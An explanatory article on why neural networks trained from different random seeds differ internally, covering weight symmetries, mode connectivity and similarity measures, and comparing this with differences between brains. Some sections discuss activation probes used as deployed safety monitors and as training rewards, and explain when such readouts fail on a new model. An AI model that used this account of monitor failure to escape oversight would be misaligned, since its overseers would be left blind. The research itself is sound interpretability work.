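# Internal differences between neural networks trained from different random seeds, compared with differences between individual brains

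## What a random seed changes and why a readout must find its feature

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns to do a task through training. A programmer writes the design, and a training procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network does its task well. Training software usually draws the starting weights at random, and a random seed is the number that determines the draw.

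Two networks with the same design and training data but different seeds usually perform about equally well, but they differ internally. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies reached accuracies between 84.4 and 85.9 percent, but their later layers arranged the same test images in noticeably different ways. The researchers likened these differences to those between individual brains and warned neuroscientists against drawing conclusions from a single network.

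AI developers have a different reason to care. Some want to detect or reward a particular concept inside a network, such as honesty, so they must know where in the network to look. The engineering and the biology share the question of whether anyone could determine that location before training.

### Units, weights and training

A network consists of units, or artificial neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. It then passes the result to units in the next layer. For a given input, the values of all the units in one layer form a list called the activation vector. A layer with 4,096 units therefore assigns each input a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A language model produces one such vector per layer for every token, which is a word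 or a piece of a word.

Training usually works by gradient descent. The software runs a batch of examples through the network and computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs were. It then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The language models discussed below went through 143,000 such steps. Because the loss depends only on the outputs, the procedure doesn't assign particular jobs to particular units.

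### What the seed sets

A computer's random number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) lists what that sequence controls in a typical network: the starting weights, the shuffling of the training data, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training to prevent overfitting. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, add random alterations of the training examples, such as flipped images. They also note that some low-level software libraries run faster when their arithmetic is not exactly repeatable, and that no seed controls this variation; an engineer can only switch it on or off. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) notes that training yields the same network each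 time if every source of variation is held fixed.

Here, "network seed" means the number that sets the starting weights and, unless an experimenter holds that order fixed, the order of the data. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained small language models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and ended up with ten runs per size. All the runs used the same code, settings and collection of English text, and differed only in their starting weights and in how the software shuffled and packed the documents.

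Even models with the same design start from very different weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) compared the initial weights of models from this family and found a distance of about √2 times the length of either weight vector. Two vectors of equal length are this far apart when they are at right angles, as two independent random draws in a space of so many dimensions nearly always are. The starting weights of different runs therefore have essentially nothing in common beyond their overall statistics.

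The finished models' test scores were generally consistent across seeds, apart from two outlier runs at the largest size, but their individual answers were less consistent. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical answers, and it settled at around 0.5. Models trained from different seeds therefore behave only approximately the same, at least when they are this small. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the output probabilities of larger models drew closer together again late in training, while those of the smallest models never did.

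### Features and dictionaries

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this claim is false". It need not correspond to a single unit. Researchers usually describe a feature as a direction in the space of activation vectors. The further an activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. To measure how far it extends, they multiply each unit's value by the matching component of the direction and add up the results.

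Researchers still debate how closely single units line up with concepts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that concepts need not align with individual neurons, but they found that neurons in one part of a language model describe the model's computations about as sparsely as the main alternative does.

That alternative is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activation vectors of a larger one. It has an encoder and a decoder, which *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes as

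f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) and x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

Here x is the activation vector and f(x) is the sparse code, a list usually much longer than x in which most entries are zero. The function σ is a simple nonlinearity and the b terms are constant offsets. The decoder computes x̂, an approximation of x, by adding a few columns of the matrix W_dec, each scaled by its entry in the code. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes codes with too many active entries. The columns of W_dec are the candidate feature directions, and together they form a dictionary.

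The sparse autoencoder has its own random seed, the dictionary seed, which sets its starting weights, so two dictionaries can differ even when they describe the same trained network. The order of a dictionary's columns is also arbitrary. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating a dictionary as the one true set of features.

### Probes, monitors and rewards

A readout is any rule that takes a network's activations and returns a number. The simplest common type is the linear probe. To build one, researchers collect inputs with known labels, such as harmful and harmless requests. They then record the activation vectors at one layer and fit one weight per unit so that the weighted sum separates the two groups.

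A monitor is a readout that runs while people use the model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, and Google has since deployed such probes in its Gemini models. When a probe's score passes a threshold, the system can intervene before the model continues. Probes suit this job because they use activations the model already computes, so they add little computation.

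The same kind of score can also serve as a reward in training. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this approach to reduce false statements by Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion weights. A stronger model with web search labeled claims in Gemma's answers as supported or hallucinated, and labeled Gemma's attempts to fix them as good or bad. The researchers fitted probes to reproduce these labels from Gemma's activations, then used two of the probes to reward the model for proper retractions and corrections. With monitoring on and the best of 32 attempted fixes chosen each time, the resulting system was 58 percent less likely to hallucinate than the original model.

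In all of these cases, the researchers used labeled examples to find the relevant direction in a finished model before using it. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) describes the normal practice as training probes once for each model. Reusing a probe on a modified model depends on what *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) calls the preserved-representation assumption, that the modified model keeps the original's internal representation closely enough for the old probe to work. Similarly, Prasad and colleagues could run their reward probes on the retrained model because it started as the model on which they had fitted the probes. Two networks trained from different seeds do not share a trained starting model in this way.

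A fixed readout is one whose weights someone sets before the network it reads has been trained.

### How brains vary

People share a coarse layout of the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, but not its fine detail. For example, the visual word form area is a patch on the underside of the left hemisphere that responds to written text. Mitchell, Fuentes-Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Word Form Area demonstrates individual and task-agnostic consistency but inter-individual variability*, scanned 82 children and 14 adults while they looked at text, faces, objects and limbs. The patch lay in the same general region in different people, but its exact position and size varied so much that it disappeared when the researchers averaged everyone's scans on a standard template brain. Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperalignment*, write more generally that the fine patterns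 of activity that carry a given piece of information are unique to each person, with further variation down to neighboring neurons, but that the pattern of similarities among the brain's responses to different stimuli is much the same across people.

Other circuits owe their form mostly to the genome. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes a theory by Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, that divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, while the mostly hardwired steering subsystem, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies rewards and drives. Evolution specified the steering circuits before a person learns any concepts. Reading, for example, is too recent an invention for humans to have evolved a dedicated brain region for it. Yet people feel shame in front of a colleague they admire, so an innate reaction has somehow become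 attached to a learned idea, even though the genome could not have specified which neurons would represent that idea. The essay calls the theory far from validated in its details.

### A reward for honesty

Suppose a developer decides, before training begins, to reward the model when it represents honesty. This is plausible because *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running probes on live models, lists honesty among the concepts that researchers have read from activations with linear classifiers. To compute the reward, the training code needs one weight for each unit in some layer. The developer might copy these weights from a probe that found the honesty direction in an earlier run, and use them in a new run with a new seed.

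If the new network represents honesty along an unrelated direction, a readout with the copied weights would detect almost none of it. Two random directions in a layer of 4,096 units typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in size, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The readout would still return a number, and training would push the model toward whatever happened to produce high values.

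Would it help to know that the two networks behave identically, or that they organize their concepts in the same way? Not by itself. Here it is necessary to separate three claims that discussions of the subject often run together:

- The networks compute the same function: they give the same output for every input.
- They have the same representational geometry: the distances between their activation vectors for a set of inputs follow the same pattern, whichever units carry them.
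- They have shared coordinates: the same direction carries the same feature in both.

A layer with two units is enough to show the difference. In network A, the first unit tracks whether a statement is honest and the second tracks whether it is formal. Network B is network A with every activation vector rotated by 90 degrees. Network C is network A with the second unit's values tripled. In B and C, the layer's outgoing weights undo the change, so all three networks produce identical outputs.

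| Statement | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, formal | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Honest, informal | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, −3) |
| Dishonest, formal | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 3) |
| Dishonest, informal | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−1, −3) |

Suppose a fixed readout returns the first unit's value. In A, it measures honesty. In B, the distances between the four statements are exactly those in A, but the readout gives 1 for both informal statements and −1 for both formal ones, so the developer ends up rewarding informality. In C, the distances have changed, but the readout still works. A fixed readout therefore needs shared coordinates, at least along the one direction it reads, and matching geometry is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for it to work.

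Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the general case for a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. Such a network computes y = W₂W₁x, and its hidden activation vector is h = W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output the same but changes every hidden vector h to Qh. A rotation preserves the geometry of the hidden vectors, but a Q that also stretches or skews the space generally changes it. Braun, Grant and Saxe could even arrange the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's outputs.

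They also found that much of this freedom disappears when the weights must solve the task perfectly with the smallest possible total squared size. All such solutions share a single geometry, which the training data fully determine, but their hidden vectors can still differ by a rotation or reflection. Pressure toward small weights can therefore explain why two networks would have the same geometry, but not why they would have the same coordinates.

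Practical networks have nonlinear units, so an arbitrary rotation in the middle of one would usually change its outputs. Reordering the units within a layer, along with their connections, never does. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that researchers normally treat the numbering of neurons as arbitrary for this reason. Reordering alone is enough to make a readout fail if it always reads honesty from unit 7.

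The geometry may not match either. When Mehrer and colleagues compared the distances among 1,000 test images in the last layer of their classifiers, two copies shared on average only 44 percent of the variance. The figure rose to 88 percent when they compared the average positions of the ten image categories. The copies arranged the categories in largely the same way but differed in how they arranged individual images within each category. This is more encouraging for broad concepts than for fine ones.

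An alignment map may still connect two networks that lack shared coordinates. It is a function, often a rotation, that converts one network's activation vectors into the other's coordinates. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that such a map exists in an idealized case where two networks give identical output scores, have final hidden layers of the same size and use every dimension of those layers. An invertible linear map (plus a constant shift, if the output layer has offsets) then converts the first network's final activation vectors into the second's. Adjusting the weights of a probe from the first network by the inverse of that map makes it give exactly the same scores on the second. But the map depends on both finished networks, so a developer who writes the reward before training cannot compute it.

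## Why training from another seed rearranges a network's interior

Networks trained from different seeds end up arranged differently for two reasons. First, networks have symmetries, meaning that some rearrangements of the weights leave every output unchanged and so have the same loss. Second, the training data underdetermine the network's behavior, so two runs can learn different functions. An alignment map applied after training can undo differences due to symmetry, but it cannot recover a feature that one of the networks never learned.

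### Swapping and rescaling units

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). ReLU turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The network's output is 3h₁ − h₂. The table shows how this network and two rearranged versions of it process the input (3, 1).

| Version | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
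| Original | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = 2 | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 4 | 3·2 − 1·4 = 2 |
| Units swapped | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 4 | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = 2 | −1·4 + 3·2 = 2 |
| Swapped, first unit doubled | ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂) = 8 | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = 2 | −½·8 + 3·2 = 2 |

The swap moves each unit together with its incoming and outgoing weights. In the last row, one unit's incoming weights are doubled and its outgoing weight is halved. The network's output stays the same for every input because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c.

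A layer of 512 units has 512! orderings, or about 10¹¹⁶⁶. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put the total for a network with three such layers at about 10³⁴⁹⁸, compared with roughly 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe.

Training can settle the scale of a unit's weights but not the unit's position in its layer. Many training recipes include weight decay, which favors small weights, and for each ReLU unit only one way of dividing scale between incoming and outgoing weights gives the smallest total squared size. Reordering the units doesn't change the size of the weights. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual random draw makes every ordering of the starting weights equally likely, and that if the starting weights are reordered, gradient descent produces final weights reordered in the same way. Even if a new network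 has a single unit for honesty in a layer of 512, a readout fixed to one position therefore has only a 1 in 512 chance of reading that unit.

### Rotating the residual stream

Transformers, the design behind most current language models, have a larger symmetry. A transformer keeps a running activation vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each block reads from the stream through one set of matrices and adds its result back through another.

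An engineer can rotate the whole stream with a rotation matrix R by replacing every writing matrix U with RU and every reading matrix W with WRᵀ, where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation. The two changes cancel, as in the two-layer network of Braun, Grant and Saxe, so the blocks compute what they did before.

The remaining step is normalization, which rescales the stream before a block reads it. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned number called a gain. Rotation doesn't change the vector's length, so the divisor stays the same. But each gain belongs to a particular coordinate, so the gains can break the symmetry. If the engineer multiplies the gains into the reading matrices that follow and then sets the gains to 1, the rotation is an exact symmetry. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear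 Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, use a similar rewriting for LayerNorm, an alternative that also subtracts the mean.

The hidden units inside a block can't be freely rotated, because their nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. Because the results differ, no change to the next layer's weights can compensate for the rotation on every input. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the next layer can't compensate even for rescaling the units, only for reordering them.

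The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can also break the symmetry. Under plain gradient descent, rotating the starting weights rotates the whole course of training. Adam, a widely used alternative, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, so its first step moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about the same distance. A gradient of (3, 4) gives a step in the direction (1, 1). If we rotate that gradient to (5, 0), the step goes along (1, 0), which is not the rotation of (1, 1). The original and rotated networks compute the same function at the start, but Adam trains them differently, so it may make some orientations of the stream more likely than others. But it applies the same rule to every coordinate, so it cannot favor one ordering of them.

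### Privileged bases

A layer has a privileged basis when its design or training makes the directions of single units special. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether layers with nonlinear units have one. They took an image classifier with 92 percent accuracy, applied a random rotation to one layer just before its nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the later ones. They then repeated this for each subsequent layer. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as when they replaced the same layers with random, untrained ones.

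Features are easier to match between networks when a layer has a privileged basis. If features tend to sit on single neurons, a researcher looking for one in a second network's 512-neuron layer has 512 candidates to check. Without a privileged basis, the feature could lie along any direction in a 512-dimensional space. The residual stream is an intermediate case. Nothing in its design obviously singles out its axes, but Brown and colleagues cite evidence that some unusually large features line up with them.

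Even with a privileged basis, two networks may not put the same features on their units. Brown and colleagues found that networks trained from different seeds ended up with different sets of unit directions that worked about equally well.

### Runs that learn different functions

Symmetries never change a network's output, so if two runs give different answers to the same input, they differ in a way that no relabeling can remove. Such disagreements are common even when overall scores are nearly identical. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained an image classifier from 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. Accuracy ranged from 89.01 to 90.83 percent, with a standard deviation of only 0.23 points. When 500 seeds were trained longer, the spread stopped narrowing once accuracy leveled off.

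Summers and Dinneen compared individual answers on the same dataset. Their networks were right about 90 percent of the time, yet two of them disagreed on an average of 10.7 percent of the test images. At least one network must be wrong wherever two disagree, so two such networks could disagree on at most about 20 percent of images. On ImageNet, a larger and harder image collection, the networks averaged 71.9 percent accuracy and disagreed on 20.7 percent of images.

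Comparing only the networks' final decisions may understate how much they differ. In *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024) propose comparing the scores behind those decisions, since two networks with the same accuracy can draw different boundaries between categories. They also note that earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether the starting weights or the order of the data matters more.

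Summers and Dinneen found that networks disagreed about as often whichever source of randomness varied. Pairs disagreed on 10.7 percent of images when only the starting weights changed, 10.6 percent when only the data order changed, and 10.5 percent when everything was fixed except tiny arithmetic variations in a software library. They then held all of these fixed and changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could store, for instance from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three passes through the data, one such pair had accuracies of 30.85 and 41.27 percent, though both networks finished at about 90 percent. Across 100 runs with different one-bit changes, pairs disagreed on 10.6 percent of images. A small language model showed the same pattern, with 17.7 percent disagreement from one-bit changes and 17.4 percent from all sources together.

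The effect was weaker on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, where one-bit changes produced only about half as much disagreement as all the sources together. In linear models, which have no hidden layer, none of the test predictions changed, but adding a single hidden layer was enough to bring the instability back.

To test how long this sensitivity lasts, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, copied a partly trained network, disturbed one copy slightly, and trained both with the same data order and the same other noise. Disturbing a single weight early in training reliably drove the copies apart, but the effect faded quickly with later disturbances. Summers and Dinneen still saw nearly the full spread in final accuracy when they introduced randomness only after 50 of 500 passes through the data. The results are compatible because Kwok and colleagues disturbed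 the network once, while Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue to the end. Kwok and colleagues also report that models starting from common pretrained weights are more stable by orders of magnitude.

### How much remains after the best permutation

Researchers have tried to remove the symmetries and see what difference is left. The usual test mixes the weights of two networks, θ_A and θ_B, in varying proportions, and measures the loss L of the mixture. The loss barrier is the largest value, for λ between 0 and 1, of

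L((1−λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − (1−λ)L(θ_A) − λL(θ_B).

Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the barrier between them is near zero, meaning that every mixture on the straight line between their weights works about as well as they do. Mixing the weights without first reordering the units usually fails because it blends units with unrelated functions. In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that for most networks found by ordinary training, some reordering of the units would remove the barrier.

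Ainsworth and colleagues developed a fast way to look for that reordering, called weight matching, which reorders network B's units to bring B's weights as close as possible to A's. Finding the exact best ordering is computationally intractable for networks with several layers, so the algorithm improves one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and stops when nothing changes. They used it to connect two wide ResNets, a common type of image classifier, with no barrier on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet the barrier fell by 67 percent, and narrow networks stayed disconnected. They also constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering could connect, which shows that connectivity depends on the training process and not on the network's design alone.

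Later work extended the method. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) adapted weight matching to models that send each input through a few of many subnetworks. For ordinary transformers, Theus and colleagues found that reordering was not enough. They trained small models from scratch, then learned the alignment by minimizing the loss of the mixture:

| Alignment | Barrier, image transformer on CIFAR-10 | Barrier, small GPT-2 language model |
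|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Reordering only | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Reordering, plus rotation of the residual stream | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The rotation that weight matching found as a starting point was substantial, turning the residual stream through angles spread about evenly around the circle, as an arbitrary rotation would. The models had no shared coordinates in the residual stream, although they were all trained with Adam.

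A zero barrier does not prove that two networks are the same apart from symmetries. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged very wide networks without aligning them. For ResNets 32 times the usual width, the averaged network was only 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals, compared with 5.1 points when weight matching was used to align them first. Randomly shuffling the units before averaging did little harm. Ito and colleagues explain that each layer of the averaged network produces roughly a scaled-down sum of the two originals' outputs at that layer. The originals interfere little with each other in the shared weights, so the averaged network behaves as if it were combining their predictions.

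Brown and colleagues had already measured the match between units directly. When they widened a ResNet by up to 32 times, the barrier after the best reordering fell, but the correlation between paired units stayed nearly flat. Weight mixing therefore works partly because wide networks are robust, and a low barrier does not show that a particular unit has a counterpart in the other network.

### Whether training erases the starting point

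Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, tested one version of the idea that longer or better training might make the starting weights irrelevant. They multiplied a ResNet's random starting weights by factors from 0.1 to 2.5 and measured how much the final accuracy depended on the factor, averaging over ten seeds each time.

The effect of scale depended on the training recipe. With plain gradient descent in small steps, accuracy fell from 85.0 percent at the smallest scale to 58.6 percent at the largest, even though every network fitted its training data almost perfectly. Training for 5,000 passes through the data barely changed this gap. Adam and two other modern optimizers reduced it to between 4 and 5 points, and a well-tuned recipe with larger steps, momentum, weight decay and randomly altered images removed it.

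This shows that training can erase the scale of the starting weights. Das and colleagues averaged over seeds, so their result doesn't show that different seeds lead to the same interior. Summers and Dinneen used a similar recipe, with large steps, momentum and the same kinds of regularization, and their networks still classified more than a tenth of the test images differently.

Ordinary training cannot make the order of units agree across networks, because it treats all orderings alike. A developer would have to make the units unequal by design, and Bürgin and colleagues found that this is hard to do. They studied networks in which each unit lacks a different set of incoming connections, so that swapping two units is no longer an exact symmetry. Features still ended up on different units in separately trained copies. A unit with no connection to one pixel can often get the same information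 from neighboring pixels, so on real data the units remain nearly interchangeable.

The units took consistent roles only when the researchers filled the missing connections with large random weights that were the same in every run and stayed fixed during training. Bürgin and colleagues argue that the more strongly these fixed weights determine each unit's role, the less the layer can learn features of its own.

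## Measuring how similar two networks are inside

A review cited in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) lists more than thirty ways to score how similar two networks are inside. The scores differ mainly in which differences between networks they ignore. Under a strict score, two networks count as different even if only the numbering of their units differs. A lenient score can be perfect even when a readout from one network would fail on the other.

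The calculations start the same way. Researchers run the same n inputs through both networks and record the activation vectors of one layer in each. This gives two tables, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per unit. Researchers usually then subtract each column's average so only differences between inputs count.

### From single units to neighborhoods

The strictest comparison correlates unit 1 in one network with unit 1 in the other, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. It ignores only differences in each unit's scale and average value. Because the numbering of units is arbitrary, researchers usually first correlate every unit in one network with every unit in the other and choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. A looser version allows several units in one network to be matched to the same unit in the other.

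Orthogonal Procrustes distance also ignores rotations and reflections. It is the gap that remains after rotating one network's activation vectors as close as possible to the other's:

d² = min over R of ‖X − YR‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗.

Here R can be any rotation or reflection, ‖·‖² is the sum of a table's squared entries, and ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which are the amounts by which it stretches space along its main axes. If one layer has fewer units, researchers add columns of zeros to its table until the two match in width. They often also rescale both tables to the same total size, so overall scale doesn't count. The calculation also gives the best R, which is an alignment map. Some versions ignore more differences. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) first reduces each set of responses to the 15 directions along which it varies most, so its Procrustes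 score doesn't depend on anything outside them.

Linear CKA ignores rotation, reflection and overall scale too, but it doesn't search for a rotation. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, define it as

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

For each pair of units, one from each network, the numerator of CKA multiplies their activations on each input and adds up the products over all inputs. It then squares these sums and adds them together. We get the same number if we multiply the dot product of every pair of inputs in X by their dot product in Y and add up the results. The dot product of two activation vectors is large when a network responds strongly and similarly to both inputs, so CKA is high when the same pairs of inputs produce similar activations in both networks.

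Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, came from neuroscience and usually works with distances. For each network, researchers build a dissimilarity matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the distance between the activation vectors for inputs i and j. They list the n(n − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal, call the lists d_A and d_B, and correlate them. Representational consistency is the square of that correlation:

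r² = Cov(d_A, d_B)² / (Var(d_A) · Var(d_B)).

Mehrer and colleagues used a score of this kind when they found 44 percent shared variance between image classifiers. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66 across the 499,500 pairwise distances among 1,000 images. With ordinary Euclidean distances, RSA ignores rotation, reflection and overall scale. Some researchers correlate the ranks of the distances, which also ignores any stretching that keeps the distances in the same order.

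Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives the same score after any invertible linear map of X or Y, including maps that stretch some directions and shrink others. It finds a weighted sum of the units in X and a weighted sum of the units in Y that correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until no dimensions remain. The score is the average of the correlations or of their squares. Two variants are designed to keep faint, noisy directions from dominating this average. SVCCA first discards the directions with the least variation. PWCCA keeps them all but gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the original activations. PWCCA's weights depend on the individual units, so unlike plain CCA, its score can change when a layer is rotated.

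Linear regression is related to CCA but asymmetric. It predicts each unit in X from all the units in Y, and the similarity score is the share of variance explained. Applying an invertible linear map to Y doesn't change the score, but applying one to X can.

To calculate nearest-neighbor overlap, researchers find the k other inputs with the closest activation vectors to each input in each network, then average the fraction of neighbors that the two lists share. This measure ignores most of the geometry, since distances can change without affecting the score as long as the lists stay the same. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, recommend neighbor-based measures for studying local structure. They also describe a version that pairs a point in one network with a point in the other when each is among the other's nearest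 neighbors. This version measures distances between the two spaces, so the spaces must already share coordinates.

### A perfect score in the wrong coordinates

Suppose a layer has two units, and four inputs give the activation vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) in network A. Network B has the same points rotated by 90 degrees: (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 0). Every column already averages zero. The matrices XᵀX and YᵀY both have 2s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while YᵀX has 0s on the diagonal and −2 and 2 elsewhere. This gives

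CKA = (4 + 4) / (√8 · √8) = 1.

Across the four inputs, unit 1 has the values 1, 0, −1, 0 in A and 0, −1, 0, 1 in B, so the correlation between the two sets of values is 0. A fixed readout that uses unit 1 to tell the first input from the third works perfectly in A but returns 0 for both inputs in B. A high CKA therefore does not show that the same readout will work in both networks.

Stretching a layer, as in the earlier honesty example, can lower a similarity score without breaking the readout. Suppose network C is identical to network A, except that the first unit's values are tripled.

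| Comparison with network A | Network B (rotated) | Network C (unit 1 tripled) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two unit 1s | 0 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.78 |
| Representational consistency | 1 | 0.10 |
| Average canonical correlation | 1 | 1 |

One-to-one matching could make the readout work in B, because the 90-degree rotation happens to give unit 2 in B exactly the same readings as unit 1 in A. After a 45-degree rotation, each unit in B would correlate with both units in A at about 0.71 in absolute value, so none would have an exact counterpart, even though CKA would still be 1.

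### Matching layers across seeds

No similarity score is right for every purpose, but Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple way to check whether a score is any good. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different starting weights. For each layer in one copy, they used the score to find the most similar layer in another copy, and counted a success if the two layers were at the same depth.

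| Measure | Corresponding layer found (%) |
|---|---|
| CCA, average correlation | 1.4 |
| CCA, average squared correlation | 10.6 |
| SVCCA, average squared correlation | 15.1 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |

This result helped make CKA popular, but CKA's advantage did not carry over to transformers. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the check on ten translation models, every measure did reasonably well at most of the places they tested. In the residual stream, linear CKA found the right layer 73.6 percent of the time, compared with 95.2 percent for CCA with squared correlations.

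Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested whether a similarity score could pick out, from six candidates, the network with the same design as a trained target network. The matching network was usually trained from a different seed than the target. CKA ranked the right design first for the targets they tested, but some wrong designs scored nearly as high. Linear regression sometimes chose the wrong design. For example, it matched some layers of an ordinary image classifier to a network with feedback connections, which the classifier doesn't have.

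Both checks test only whether the right candidate scores higher than the wrong ones. A score can pass even if corresponding layers only partly match, and neither tests whether the layers share coordinates.

### Differences that affect behavior

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, argued that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and not to changes that don't (specificity). They tested for both properties on BERT, an early language model with 12 layers of 768 units.

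The specificity test compared models trained from different seeds. Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own model, so a change of seed had more effect than a large change in depth. CKA did better, placing layer 7 closer to its counterpart in the other model than to layers 4 or 10 of its own. Procrustes distance could distinguish layers that were at least four or five layers apart.

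To test sensitivity, the researchers deleted directions from a model's last layer, starting with those that varied least, until the measured difference between the damaged and original layers exceeded the usual difference between two seeds. They then checked how well a linear probe could still judge whether a sentence was positive or negative. The probe scored 80 percent on the intact layer, and guessing would score 50 percent.

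| Measure | Directions deleted before the change stood out (%) | Probe accuracy by then (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55 | 75 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85 | 70 |
| Linear CKA | 97 | 63 |

Measured by CKA, the damage was no larger than a change of seed until only about 23 of the 768 directions were left. By then, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

Some of the variation between seeds that a specificity test treats as noise does affect behavior. Ding and colleagues compared 100 copies of BERT that had the same pretrained weights but different seeds for their final training. The copies did about equally well on familiar data, but their accuracy on a set of trick questions ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. A copy's internal distance from the best copy predicted the gap in accuracy moderately well, with rank correlations of 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for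 Procrustes distance and 0.46 for CKA.

The measures did much worse when the pretraining seeds also varied. On a test of numerical reasoning, no rank correlation exceeded 0.13. For image classifiers trained from scratch with different seeds, the correlations with accuracy on corrupted images averaged 0.06 or less. In these cases, similarity scores were almost useless for predicting which networks would fail on unusual inputs.

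### Few inputs and many units

CCA cannot distinguish between networks when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. A linear map can then usually turn any set of activation vectors into any other. Kornblith and colleagues proved that, in this case, every measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same score whatever the networks have learned. For this reason, Ding and colleagues could not compute PWCCA for their image classifiers.

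CKA remains usable, but the standard formula is biased upward. If two layers of p units each produce only independent random noise, their linear CKA over n inputs is about p/(p + n). With 4,096 units and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.80, even though the layers have nothing in common. This happens because random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so both layers represent every pair of inputs as dissimilar, and this shared pattern raises the score. Real activations usually vary along far fewer directions than there are units, so the inflation is smaller in practice. Using more inputs reduces it, and Lu and colleagues list an unbiased version of CKA among its variants.

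### Dominance by the largest directions

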